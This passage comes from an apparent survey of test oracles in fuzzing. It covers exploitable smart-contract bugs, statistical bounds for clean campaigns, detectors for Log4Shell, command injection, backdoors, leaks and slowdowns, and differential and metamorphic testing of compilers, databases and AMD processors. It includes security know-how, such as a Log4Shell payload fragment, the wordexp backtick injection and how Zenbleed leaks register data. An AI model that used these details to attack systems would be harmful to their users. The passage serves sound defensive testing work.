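For *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022. Most came from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete for rewards by finding bugs in contracts before release. The rest came from attacks on contracts already in use, or from hackers who reported a weakness for a reward. Zhang and colleagues kept the 385 that an ordinary remote user could exploit.

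They then reviewed 37 detection tools and methods from research and industry, and listed 17 types of bug that at least one of them looks for. They counted a bug as detectable if it belonged to any of these types, which assumes that every tool works perfectly. Even so, 306 of the 385 bugs (79.5 percent) were undetectable. To check this, they ran two leading tools on the collection, and neither found any of the 306.

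Zhang and colleagues blame the oracles, since nearly all the tools use either simple general rules or rules written by hand for one project. They sorted the 306 bugs into seven categories by cause. For five of these, with 182 bugs, they could describe the mistake in general terms, so an oracle could be built that works on many contracts. The other two categories, 75 accounting errors and 49 faults each peculiar to one contract, have no general oracle. Accounting errors occur in many projects, but a tool can recognise one only if it is given the formula that the particular project was meant to use. These two categories make up 124 bugs, or 32 percent of the 385.

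A contract called Redacted Cartel had a fault of the last kind. It let a token owner give another user an allowance, meaning permission to spend a certain number of the owner's tokens. Suppose Alice gives Bob an allowance of 10 tokens and gives Eve none. Eve asks the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob, which it permits because zero doesn't exceed her allowance. The contract should then subtract zero from Eve's allowance. Because of one wrong variable, it instead subtracts zero from Bob's allowance and records the result as Eve's, so she can now spend 10 of Alice's tokens.

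Every operation here is legal and the program ends normally. The faulty line runs on every transfer of this type, so any fuzzer that made a successful transfer would execute it. Several audits, some using automatic tools, missed the bug before a hacker reported it and received $560,000. Stronger methods can fail in the same way. A wrong interest calculation cost the lending service Compound more than $80 million, after nine audits and a formal verification of the contract.

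The 79.5 percent figure needs the same caution as the figures for planted faults. Developers may already have run the tools and fixed the bugs these reported, so the collection may contain too few detectable bugs. The figure covers bugs that remained late in development or after release, so it is weak evidence about all the bugs that programmers write. Many of the 37 tools also analyse code without running it, so the study measures the limits of general-purpose oracles as a whole, not just crash detectors.

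### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes bugs that survived for a different reason. A member of the company's security team audited projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, for years. In December 2024, the audit found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GStreamer had two test drivers, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and its code coverage was about 19 percent.

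Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, looked better, with 16 drivers and about 60 percent coverage. But the OSS-Fuzz build left out DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format that Ubuntu's document viewers also load. A critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, testers had concentrated on the code that reads files and neglected the code that writes them. The fuzzers missed these bugs mainly because they seldom or never ran the faulty code, so a better oracle would have made little difference.

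GitHub also describes bugs in code that a fuzzer does run without triggering the failure. In one example, a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number supplied by the client. The fuzzer executed this function 1,910 times but never tried 4,312, the one value that causes a division by zero. A bug in the library libxml2 appears only with an input larger than two gigabytes, while some fuzzers stop at one megabyte. A bug in Poppler appears only after a counter has gone up about four billion times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers usually allow each run well under a second. Existing oracles could recognise all these failures if they occurred.

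This evidence seems to favour coverage, and GitHub advises getting it above 90 percent before switching on ASan. But Görz and colleagues recommend that researchers put less effort into coverage and more into oracles. Part of the disagreement comes from how each group found its bugs. GitHub's team was looking for security vulnerabilities, mostly of kinds that sanitizers already cover, so its list was unlikely to include bugs that only make a program return a wrong answer. Görz and colleagues planted faults without regard to whether an oracle existed for them. GitHub's advice suits a project like GStreamer, where most of the code never runs, but it cannot help with a fault like Redacted Cartel's, because ordinary use already runs the faulty code.

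Testers also have practical reasons to stay with crashes. *Software Bug Detection* (Böhme, Christakis and colleagues, 2023), a report on a research seminar, summarises a talk by Alastair Donaldson, whose method Google used to find wrong results in Android graphics drivers. Donaldson said that most of fuzzing's large-scale success is limited to crashes. To find wrong results, testers need more than an oracle. They must also build generators that produce valid inputs, keep those inputs valid while shortening them for a bug report, and work out which reports concern the same bug.

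### What a campaign with no reports shows

Testers often fuzz a program for days without getting any reports. Böhme (2018) notes in *Assurance in Software Testing* that practitioners want to know what assurance such a campaign gives them. Basic statistics partly answers this question.

Suppose the runs are independent and the fuzzer always draws its inputs from the same distribution. Let *p* be the probability that a run fails in a way that the oracle flags. The probability of no flags in *n* runs is

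(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a clean campaign is very unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean campaign has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. After a million runs without a flag, a tester can be 95 percent confident that flaggable failures occur in at most about three runs per million. The program may still contain a bug that causes such failures, but this fuzzer's inputs rarely trigger it.

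To say anything about real failures, the tester also needs to know how many of them the oracle flags. Let *r* be the rate of real failures and *s* the share of failing runs that the oracle flags, and assume no false alarms. Then p = s × r, so

r ≤ 3/(s × n)

If the oracle flags one failing run in ten, a million clean runs limit real failures to about 30 per million. If it flags no failing runs, every run will be clean however often the program fails, so clean runs put no limit on the failure rate. This happens when a crash oracle checks the sorting routine that drops duplicates.

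The value of *s* is hard to estimate. The 28.3 percent that Görz and colleagues measured can't be used, because it is a share of faults rather than failures, and one fault may cause a failure in every run while another does so once in a billion runs. Estimating *s* requires a sample of real failures found without the oracle. Such a sample contains only the kinds of failure that somebody knew how to find, so the estimate will be too high if there are other kinds that the oracle never flags. Stating a separate bound for each class of failure is safer. The same reasoning applies to automated red teaming, where *s* is the share of harmful replies that the judge model flags.

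The bound also applies only to inputs the fuzzer generates. An attacker who studies the code to choose an input may succeed on the first attempt.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) approaches the problem by treating fuzzing as an ecological survey. Ecologists who have caught some of the insects in a forest can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. For a fuzzer, a species can be a path through the program, combined with whether the run crashed. The estimate, known as Good-Turing, is simple:

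probability of a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / number of runs

Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, an image library, with ASan switched on. After 24 hours and 124.8 million runs, the fuzzer had found no crashes, and 95 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run would take a new path was therefore about 8 in 10 million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so its chance should be no higher. The 3/n rule gives a bound about 30 times lower, because it counts only crashes. Böhme's estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, since it shows how fast the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. After a week, the fuzzer had found an estimated 99.7 percent of the paths it could ever reach.

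Böhme limits the guarantee to vulnerabilities that the oracle can detect, and the sorting routine shows why this matters. A million random lists of five numbers from 1 to 10 contain every possible pattern of larger, smaller and equal items, each about a hundred times or more. No path occurs only once, so the estimated chance of new behaviour is zero, even though most of the routine's answers are wrong.

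Even for crashes, the assumption that runs are independent fails in most modern fuzzing, because coverage-guided fuzzers build on their earlier inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators that ignore this dependence substantially underestimate the remaining risk. The 3/n rule also assumes independent runs, so it is only a rough guide for coverage-guided fuzzing.

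With purely random fuzzing, the Good-Turing estimate can instead be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, note that testers often count pieces of code as species, and one run can execute many new pieces together. In their example, the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. When they instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

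Lee and Böhme compared both methods' estimates with the crash rates they observed in four programs. Depending on the program, the older method's average error was 124 to 3,557 times the observed rate, and the new method's was 39 to 348 times. Both methods overestimated the rate, which is the safer error for a tester worried about crashes. But the comparison used only bugs that crashed the program, so it doesn't show how many silent failures remained.

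An oracle that measures a quantity lets testers estimate, from the values seen so far, the risk that further fuzzing would reveal a larger one. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does this, using the statistics of rare extremes, for fuzzers that look for differences between the outputs or behaviour of similar runs. A crash oracle returns only "crash" or "no crash", so a campaign that finds no crashes provides no smaller failures from which to make such an estimate.

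## How is a detector built for a new class of failure?

A tester who knows of a class of failure that crash oracles miss can write a detector for it, meaning a small oracle that a fuzzer applies to every run. This usually takes four steps:

1. Choose an effect that software can observe. "An attacker takes control" is too vague, but "the program starts a shell" is specific enough.
2. Find a point that every such effect must pass through, such as a library function or a request to the operating system, and put the check there.
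3. Choose a marker, something that would appear at that point only if the input had put it there.
4. Run the detector on correct programs to see how often it raises a false alarm.

The simplest detectors are a single line of code. JsonSanitizer is a Java library that cleans data so that a website can place it inside a script on a page. If the cleaned text contained the tag "</script>", a browser would end the script there and might run whatever an attacker had written next. *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (Meumertzheim, 2022) shows a fuzz test that passes each input to the library and asserts that the output doesn't contain this tag. The test exposed a real vulnerability, in which the library removed a stray backslash from inside a tag in the input and left "</script>" in the output. Correct output never contains the tag, so its presence indicates a failure. This check suits only libraries meant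 to remove the tag, whereas the detectors below work on many programs.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library for writing log messages. In 2014 it gained a feature that replaced certain expressions in a message with values fetched through JNDI, a standard Java interface for looking up objects by name. The name could refer to a server anywhere on the internet, and the object could contain code. If a program logged usernames, for instance, an attacker could enter such an expression as a username and make the program run code from the attacker's server. Exploiting this flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, needs no illegal memory access and causes no crash.

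According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the incident, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Log4j's developers on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. On 16 December, Google (2021) announced that the security company Code Intelligence had extended Jazzer, its fuzzer for Java, to detect this type of flaw.

The new check intercepts calls to the Java function that performs JNDI lookups and examines the requested name. An administrator may have configured a remote lookup, so Jazzer looks for a marker, a fixed remote address that an ordinary program has no reason to request. If the program tries to look up this address, the address almost certainly came from the fuzzer's input, so an attacker could have supplied a different one. Jazzer then stops the run and reports the attempted lookup, so the tester doesn't need a malicious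 server.

Meumertzheim, an engineer at Code Intelligence, demonstrated the check with a fuzz test that passes generated text to Log4j as an error message. After 284 seconds, Jazzer reported an input that contained "${jndi:ldap:" and the marker address among random characters.

Meumertzheim warns that this success came with hindsight. Finding the flaw also required a change to how Jazzer observes lookups in Java's tables. This is presumably because Log4j uses a table to recognise keywords such as "jndi", which the fuzzer would otherwise have had to guess. The test finds the flaw only if the tester fuzzes Log4j itself, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service started doing so only after the disclosure. A JNDI check alone would therefore probably not have exposed Log4Shell earlier.

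The danger of JNDI lookups was already known. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists a 2016 Black Hat talk that showed how attackers could use them to run code, and further research in 2017 and 2019. Jazzer became public in February 2021 but had no check for these lookups until December. Code Intelligence had a working check within about a week of the Log4j flaw becoming famous. The delay occurred because nobody had turned the published attack into an oracle.

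The company then released the check as open source. Meumertzheim explains in *Finding the log4j RCE With Fuzzing* that OSS-Fuzz would therefore search all its Java projects for similar flaws. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, later used a copy of Log4Shell as a test problem. Its organisers considered the flaw easy to recognise, partly because Jazzer had a sanitizer for this class of flaw.

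### Commands that an input should not start

Jazzer's check covers one Java interface. Google's SystemSan works at the lower level of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A program in any language needs a system call to start another program or open a file. SystemSan observes these calls through ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one process monitor another, and looks for signs that an input can make the program run arbitrary commands.

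In 2022, Google reported that SystemSan had found a serious vulnerability in TinyGLTF, a C++ library that reads files describing 3D scenes. These files can name the images a scene uses, and TinyGLTF passed those names to "wordexp", a standard function that expands abbreviations in file paths as a command shell does. But wordexp also runs any command between backticks. In Google's demonstration, an image name in a scene file contained a command to create a new file, and loading the scene created the file.

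ASan would not have detected the TinyGLTF vulnerability (CVE-2022-3008), because wordexp behaved as documented and every memory access was legal. Command injection had been a familiar class of attack for many years, but this instance was new, and the fuzzer found it without being told where to look. SystemSan therefore did more than Jazzer had done with Log4Shell, where the developers already knew the bug they wanted to reproduce.

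*SEMSAN* (Sanft and Toffalini, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the same approach. It lets analysts write small programs that monitor events inside the Linux kernel and check rules about files, users and permissions. It reproduced ten known vulnerabilities and found five unknown ones. One of the five had been in ViewVC, a tool for browsing source code, for 21 years. It was a path traversal, in which an input makes a program access a file outside the folder it should stay in.

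How well this works depends on how clearly the chosen effect separates failures from normal behaviour. Few image names should start a command, but many programs open files that an input names. In October 2022, a new sanitizer for arbitrary file access produced a report on elfutils, a set of tools for examining program files. The sanitizer's developer had to ask whether this was a bug or expected behaviour (Vereshchagin, 2022, *Fuzzing elfutils*). Vereshchagin liked the idea of the sanitizer but doubted that an attacker could exploit this case. The sanitizer had correctly detected that an input could choose which file to open, but only somebody familiar with elfutils could say whether that was a failure.

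### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives access to anyone who knows the right input. Its author decides what it does, which might be to start a shell, skip a password check or read memory. A tester therefore can't choose one marker that fits every backdoor.

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors by comparing runs that should have similar effects. A login program, for example, should react similarly to every wrong password. If one wrong password makes it run a command, that password may trigger a backdoor.

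ROSA, a backdoor detector, works in two phases. It first fuzzes the program for one minute and saves the inputs that executed new combinations of code sections. It assumes that none of these triggered a backdoor, since random inputs are unlikely to do so that soon. It then fuzzes for hours and compares each new input with the saved input that executed the most similar code. It measures the difference between two runs by counting the code sections that only one of them executed.

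Suppose a new input executes sections 1, 2, 3 and 4, while saved input A executes 1 and 3, and saved input B executes only 2. The distance is 2 to A and 3 to B, so ROSA compares the new input with A. If the new run used the system calls "read" and "open" but A used only "open", ROSA reports the new input because of the extra "read".

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, taken from router software and attacks on open-source projects. The other ten were artificial, and a researcher outside the ROSA project planted most of them. The team ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours per run. With ordinary starting inputs, ROSA never found the backdoor in a Belkin router, so they added ten runs with inputs aimed at the code that reads web addresses, and ROSA found it in seven of those.

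Of the 180 runs, 156 found the backdoor, after an hour and a half on average. In the other 24, the fuzzer never triggered it. The oracle flagged the backdoor whenever the fuzzer triggered it.

This is a perfect result for the oracle, but it rests on 17 backdoors, and repeated runs on the same backdoor add little evidence. Even if these 17 were a random sample, the oracle could miss up to about 16 percent of all backdoors. The oracle also compares only the types of system call, not their contents. A backdoor that made a file server send a secret file instead of a public one might use the same calls as an ordinary download, so ROSA could miss it. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that an advanced backdoor might escape, but argue that hiding it would take the attacker extra work.

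ROSA also raises false alarms, mostly when the first minute of fuzzing missed some legitimate kind of input, so a person has to check each report by looking at the system calls that differ. In one report on the file server ProFTPD, the program switched to the administrator's account and started a shell after receiving an input that contained the strange command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ". Such a report is easy to judge. Checking a report took about two minutes on average.

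Kokkonis and colleagues estimate that a tester who checks reports in random order would need to read about 7 per run to have a 95 percent chance of reaching the backdoor. For the database SQLite, the average was 26. The unsuccessful Belkin runs each produced between two and six reports, all false alarms, which gives some idea of the work involved when there is no backdoor to find.

Extending the first phase reduces false alarms, because ROSA collects more legitimate inputs. But the fuzzer is also more likely to trigger the backdoor during this phase and save the triggering input as innocent. When the first phase lasted between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, at least 72 percent of runs still succeeded.

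The tests did not include the well-known backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression library xz. The backdoor responds only to an input signed with its author's private key. A fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing the signature, so even a perfect oracle would have nothing to flag.

### Leaks of secrets and addresses

Heartbleed could be detected by its overlong replies, but a program can also leak a secret in a reply of normal length. *Pipe-Cleaner* (Naaktgeboren, Tolmach and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking the sensitive data itself. The system runs a C program in an interpreter that tags each value and memory location. Rules determine how the tags change as the program runs and which tags must never reach certain operations.

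One set of rules looks for leftover secrets. When a program frees a block of memory, the old contents usually stay there until something overwrites them. Another part of the program may later receive the same block and read a password or access key from it. The rules work as follows:

1. When the program allocates a block, tag its bytes as "dirty".
2. When the program writes to a byte, remove the "dirty" tag.
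3. If the program reads a byte that is still dirty, record its address.
4. After the run, search the recorded bytes for text that looks like an access key.

Reading such memory is always a bug, but it is much less dangerous when the memory holds nothing secret, so the last step searches for secrets. The search uses patterns for known kinds of key and would probably miss a secret with no distinctive format, such as an ordinary password.

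Another set of rules detects leaked memory addresses. Operating systems load a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is. The C standard allows a program to print one of these addresses, but doing so weakens this defence. The detector tags every address that the program receives when it allocates memory. The result of any calculation that uses a tagged value is also tagged, and printing a tagged value is a violation.

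Suppose a block starts at address 8000. If the program adds 16 and prints 8016, the detector flags it because the result is still tagged. If the program instead subtracts the start of a 40-byte block from its end and prints the length, the published rules would flag that too, even though the number 40 reveals no address. The rules can also miss a leak if a program tests the address one bit at a time and prints an untagged "0" or "1" for each bit, which would reveal the whole address.

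In *Finding Information Leaks with Information Flow Fuzzing*, Gruner, Brust and Zeller change the secret and check whether the output changes, which avoids tracking every calculation.

Pipe-Cleaner shows how such a detector could work, but there is little evidence yet that it works on real software. Naaktgeboren and colleagues published the design before running the full experiments, while the rules for addresses were still being developed. The interpreter could handle only one small source file at a time, so they planned to test it on short programs they had written themselves.

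### Excessive running time

Some detectors need no marker because the effect is a quantity they can measure. If a small input takes a very long time to process, an attacker can send many such inputs and keep a server too busy to do anything else. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) searches for these inputs by estimating how many instructions each run executes and keeping an input if it takes more than the earlier ones.

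They illustrate this with quicksort, a common sorting method. A simple version of quicksort is slowest when the list is already in order. Starting from the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9, the program executes 37 lines of code. If the fuzzer happens to change the 8 to a 1, the program executes 52 lines, so the fuzzer keeps the new list and alters it further. Eventually it produces a sorted list, even though it has no information about sorting.

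The measurement therefore guides the search as well as showing whether a result is a failure. A crash oracle can't guide the search this way because it reports only whether the program crashed. Coverage doesn't help much either, since repeating a loop many times executes no new code.

The difference was large for bzip2, a file compression program. Petsios and colleagues limited the fuzzer to compressed files of at most 250 bytes. A file this size normally took about 0.0006 seconds to unpack, but SlowFuzz found some that took around 0.2 seconds, roughly 300 times as long. When coverage alone guided the fuzzer, the largest slowdown was 23.7 percent.

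Measuring time with a clock worked poorly because other activity on the computer affected the results. On the OpenBSD operating system's sorting routine, a search guided by instruction counts found inputs that caused a slowdown of 3.3 times, while a search guided by processor time never found a slowdown of more than 23 percent.

Somebody still has to decide how slow is too slow. SlowFuzz made insertion sort, another simple sorting method, 42 times slower than on its fastest input, but that is normal for insertion sort. The 0.2 seconds in bzip2 would hardly matter to someone unpacking one file but could matter to a server that unpacks thousands of files from strangers.

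A test on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, shows the same problem. SlowFuzz generated 6,201 valid patterns that slowed the search down. Petsios and colleagues then used a specialised tool to estimate how the search time grows with the length of the text. It grew faster than the square of the length for 765 of the patterns and exponentially for another 78, so only about one slow pattern in seven was in either dangerous group.

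### Costs and prior knowledge

The builders of each detector had to know something about the class of failure before they could write the check. The effort needed to build a detector varies widely, partly because some detectors leave more of the judgement to a person.

| Detector | Knowledge needed first | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer's JNDI check | Looking up a name chosen by an attacker can load code | Google awarded Code Intelligence $25,000 for the work |
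| SystemSan and SemSan | Which commands, file accesses or permissions an input should not control | SemSan slowed two large server programs by less than 1 percent, and small tests designed as a worst case by 3 to 20 percent |
| ROSA | A triggered backdoor usually changes which types of system call a program makes | About 15 minutes of checking reports per run |
| Pipe-Cleaner | Where sensitive data comes from and how it can leave the program | An interpreter, which is much slower than compiled code |
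| SlowFuzz | Which resource an attacker might exhaust | 550 lines of added code, and no slowdown beyond that of the original fuzzer |

These detectors add little computing time, except for Pipe-Cleaner. SemSan adds far less overhead than ASan because a program makes far fewer system calls than memory accesses.

Knowledge and human judgement are harder to supply. Jazzer's developers needed to know one specific attack, which gave them a marker that ordinary programs hardly ever produce. ROSA's developers, Kokkonis and colleagues, didn't need to know what any particular backdoor does, but its users have to decide whether each difference is suspicious. The developers still assumed that a backdoor would affect system calls, and they could test that assumption only on backdoors that somebody had already found or planted.

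To encourage more people to build detectors, Google (2022) offered $11,337 to anyone who added a sanitizer for new classes of bug to OSS-Fuzz. The sanitizer had to find at least two new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects.

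## Can a failure be recognised when nobody knows the right answer?

A derived oracle flags a failure when an expected relation between several runs or programs doesn't hold. It doesn't need the right answer or, unlike Jazzer's check for remote lookups, a description of the failure. If two calculators give different products for the same two numbers, at least one is wrong, and anyone can see this without doing the multiplication. Li and Su used the same idea to look for errors in sanitizers by comparing two compilers.

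### Several programs, one input

Differential testing gives one input to several programs that should produce the same result. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the technique's use on C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Generating random source code is fairly easy, but a tester would have to follow every step the computer takes to work out what the program should print. McKeeman's team instead compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output.

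If two compilers disagree, the tester doesn't know which one is at fault. With three or more, the tester can take a vote, although the majority may be wrong.

Both results can also be correct if the program does something the C standard leaves undefined, such as shifting a number by more places than it has. Whenever McKeeman's tool found a difference, it regenerated the program with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the test if the program broke a rule of the standard. The team also printed only a few digits of each fractional number, because they weren't interested in rounding differences.

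The method found new bugs every day. One compiler treated the constant 1.1 as false, although C counts every nonzero number as true. Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own. Developers didn't always welcome the reports, and McKeeman lists "Nobody would do that" among their typical replies.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, dealt with meaningless programs in advance. Their generator, Csmith, is designed to write only programs with a single meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, plus 52 kinds of behaviour for which the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it writes it and discards any piece that might break a rule. It also adds checks that run with the program, for instance to keep an array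 index inside the array. At the end, the program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from its global variables. If the checksum changes with the compiler, at least one compiler has made a mistake. (The machines must also agree on such matters as the size of an integer, so Yang and colleagues compared only those that did.)

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" documents more than 325 bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. The total includes crashes, which a crash oracle would also have caught, but every compiler tested also silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC, supplied with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

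Adding Csmith's programs to the compilers' existing test suites did not significantly increase coverage. This suggests that the existing tests executed much of the faulty code without exposing the bugs. Developers who looked only at coverage would have had little reason to add these programs.

The exception was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved most of it correct. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in its unproved parts, and the main developer responded partly by extending the proof. After about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no more wrong-code bugs in the development version.

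### One program, two inputs

Often the tester has only one program. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way whose effect on the output the tester can predict, then checks the prediction. If *f* is the program, *x* an input and *T* the change, the tester chooses a relation *R* such that every correct program satisfies

R(f(x), f(T(x)))

If the relation doesn't hold, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. If it does hold, both outputs may still be wrong.

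The sorting routine that drops duplicates shows how much depends on the relation. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. Here are three changes a tester could make to that input:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output | New output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | None | 1, 2, 3 | No failure |
| Add 10 to every item | Every item rises by 10 | 11, 12, 13 | No failure |
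| Append a second copy of the list | Every item appears twice as often | 1, 2, 3 | Failure |

Every correct sorting routine satisfies all three relations, but only the last one exposes this fault.

### A database query in three parts

A database system such as MySQL stores tables and answers queries written in SQL. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) defines a logic bug as one that makes a query return an incorrect result without crashing the system, for instance by leaving out a row.

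Differential testing helps only a little here. The early tool RAGS sent the same query to several database systems. But *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (2020) explains that this works only for the small core of SQL that all the systems support, and that even common operators behave slightly differently between systems.

*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes a relation that can be checked on a single database system. A condition in SQL can be true, false or null, which means unknown. For example, "salary > 4000" is null if the salary is missing. Every row therefore falls into exactly one of three groups, and the three groups together must contain the same rows as the whole table.

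Take a table called "staff" in which Ana earns 3,000, Ben earns 5,000 and Cho's salary is missing. The tester first asks for all the names:

SELECT name FROM staff

This returns three rows. The tester then runs the query once for each value of the condition and joins the results, keeping any duplicates. The last two columns show what two imaginary bugs would do:

| Condition added to the query | Correct result | Bug 1: the first query loses a row | Bug 2: the system thinks 5,000 is less than 4,000 |
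|---|---|---|---|
| WHERE salary > 4000 | Ben | nobody | nobody |
| WHERE NOT (salary > 4000) | Ana | Ana | Ana, Ben |
| WHERE (salary > 4000) IS NULL | Cho | Cho | Cho |
| Total | 3 rows | 2 rows | 3 rows |

Bug 1 breaks the relation, because the parts contain two rows and the whole contains three. The tester can see this without knowing who earns more than 4,000. Bug 2 goes undetected because it only moves Ben from one group to another. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes the general case, in which the three-way split misses a bug that affects an expression's value in the same way wherever the query uses it.

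The relation also works for queries that calculate a single value. The largest salary in the table must equal the largest of the three groups' maximums. Averages need more care, because the groups may differ in size, so the tester asks each group for its sum *s* and its count *c* and checks that

average of the whole = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used systems, including MySQL, SQLite and CockroachDB, and developers had fixed 125 of them by publication. The 175 included 77 logic bugs, and the rest were crashes or unexpected error messages. Their slides for the paper show one of the logic bugs, in which MySQL failed to match a row in one table with a row in another. The query without a condition returned the pair, but the three parts together returned nothing. The slides also quote Cockroach Labs, which develops CockroachDB, on why it couldn't use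 PostgreSQL as an oracle. The two systems differ slightly, and writing queries that run identically on both is "tricky".

Later work gives some idea of what the three-way split misses. *ValScope* (Lin, Chen and Wu, 2026) uses relations that predict the direction in which a result should move. If the tester changes a query to ask for the smallest value in each group instead of the largest, no result should rise. The tool traces how such a change affects the rest of the query. For example, a query that counts the groups whose largest value exceeds 100 should not return a higher count after the change.

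In one MySQL bug, a table held a single row with the value 36. MySQL correctly returned 72 for the sum of the doubled values, but when the tool removed the doubling, it returned null instead of 36. Lin and colleagues reported 67 logic bugs in six database systems, and developers had confirmed 57 of them.

For the 61 bugs found in the first 24 hours, the researchers wrote by hand the queries that older methods would have used. The three-way split exposed 4 of the 61, and four older methods together missed 48. This comparison favours the new tool because it includes only bugs that the new tool had found. Testers had also been using the older relations on these systems for years, so many of the bugs those relations can expose had probably already been fixed. The comparison still shows that many wrong results can satisfy several sensible relations at once.

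A broken relation isn't always a bug either. In Wang's MySQL report *Incorrect result with OUTE JOIN and NULL-dependent LIKE predicate on FLOAT values*, a query returned the pairs (0, 0) and (0, −0), while its parts returned (0, 0) and (−0, 0). A MySQL developer closed the report as "Not a Bug" because 0 and −0 are equivalent values. The day before, Wang had used the same kind of check in *Incorrect result with RIGHT JOIN and IS NULL predicate*, where the results differed by an extra row. MySQL's developers accepted that report as a serious bug.

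### One random program in two forms

In 2023, Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, used a derived oracle to find a flaw in AMD processors. He explains in *Zenbleed* why fuzzing a processor is difficult. When ordinary software crashes, something has usually gone wrong, but a processor runs whatever instructions it receives, and the correct result of a random program may well be a crash.

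Testers had two ways to check a processor without knowing the right answer. They could follow each random instruction with its inverse, such as an addition with a subtraction, and check that the processor returned to its starting state, but this becomes complicated on processors with as many kinds of instruction as AMD's and Intel's. They could also run the program on a second processor or a simulator and compare the results.

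Ormandy combined the two ideas and needed only one processor. Modern processors overlap instructions, run some out of order, and predict which way a program will branch so that they can start on the next instructions early. Instructions called fences limit this by making the processor finish certain earlier work first. Ormandy's fuzzer generated a random program, made a copy with fences and other harmless instructions between the original ones, and ran both. The copy may be much slower, but both should end with the same values in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on. If they don't, the processor has probably made a mistake in its internal scheduling.

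One mismatch led Ormandy to the flaw, which he named Zenbleed. It involves an instruction that sets the upper half of some large registers to zero:

1. The processor guesses the direction of a branch and runs the zeroing instruction early. To save work, it doesn't write any zeros. It marks the upper half as zero and releases the storage behind it.
2. Another operation, possibly from a different program, puts its own data in that storage.
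3. The processor discovers that it guessed wrong and undoes the zeroing by removing the mark.
4. The register's upper half now contains the other operation's data.

Ormandy compares this to using memory after it has been freed, the kind of error that ASan detects in software. An attacker could use the flaw to read about 30 kb per second from each processor core, including data from other virtual machines on the same computer. That is fast enough to capture passwords as people log in. It affected AMD's Zen 2 processors, and AMD released an update to correct it.

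The oracle used only the rule that fences don't change a program's result, and required no information about zeroing, branches or passwords. Processors have no equivalent of code coverage, so Ormandy used their performance counters, which record internal events, to steer the fuzzer towards unusual behaviour.

This oracle would miss a fault that doesn't depend on timing. If a processor always divided two particular numbers wrongly, it would give the same wrong answer with and without fences. The Pentium's division bug of the 1990s was of this kind. McKeeman writes that differential testing at DIGITAL could have caught it, though it didn't.

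### Relations mined from earlier runs

Software can also suggest relations by observing a program. A likely invariant is a property that held every time the observed runs reached a certain point in the program, for instance that a variable was never negative. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Code Review through Fuzzing and Likely Invariants*, use such properties to help developers who review changes to code. Their tool, FuzzSight, works in four steps:

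1. Fuzz the new version of the program and keep the inputs that don't crash it.
2. Run the old and new versions on these inputs, recording the values of variables just after the changed code.
3. For each input, infer properties that fit each version's values, such as equations and inequalities.
4. Measure how far the two sets of properties differ, and flag the location if a difference keeps appearing across inputs.

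FuzzSight uses four measures of difference and flags a location if at least two of them agree. For one of these measures, if *U* and *V* are the two sets of properties, the distance is

1 − 2 × (number of shared properties) / (size of U + size of V)

If the old version yields four properties and the new one yields three, with two in common, the distance is 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43.

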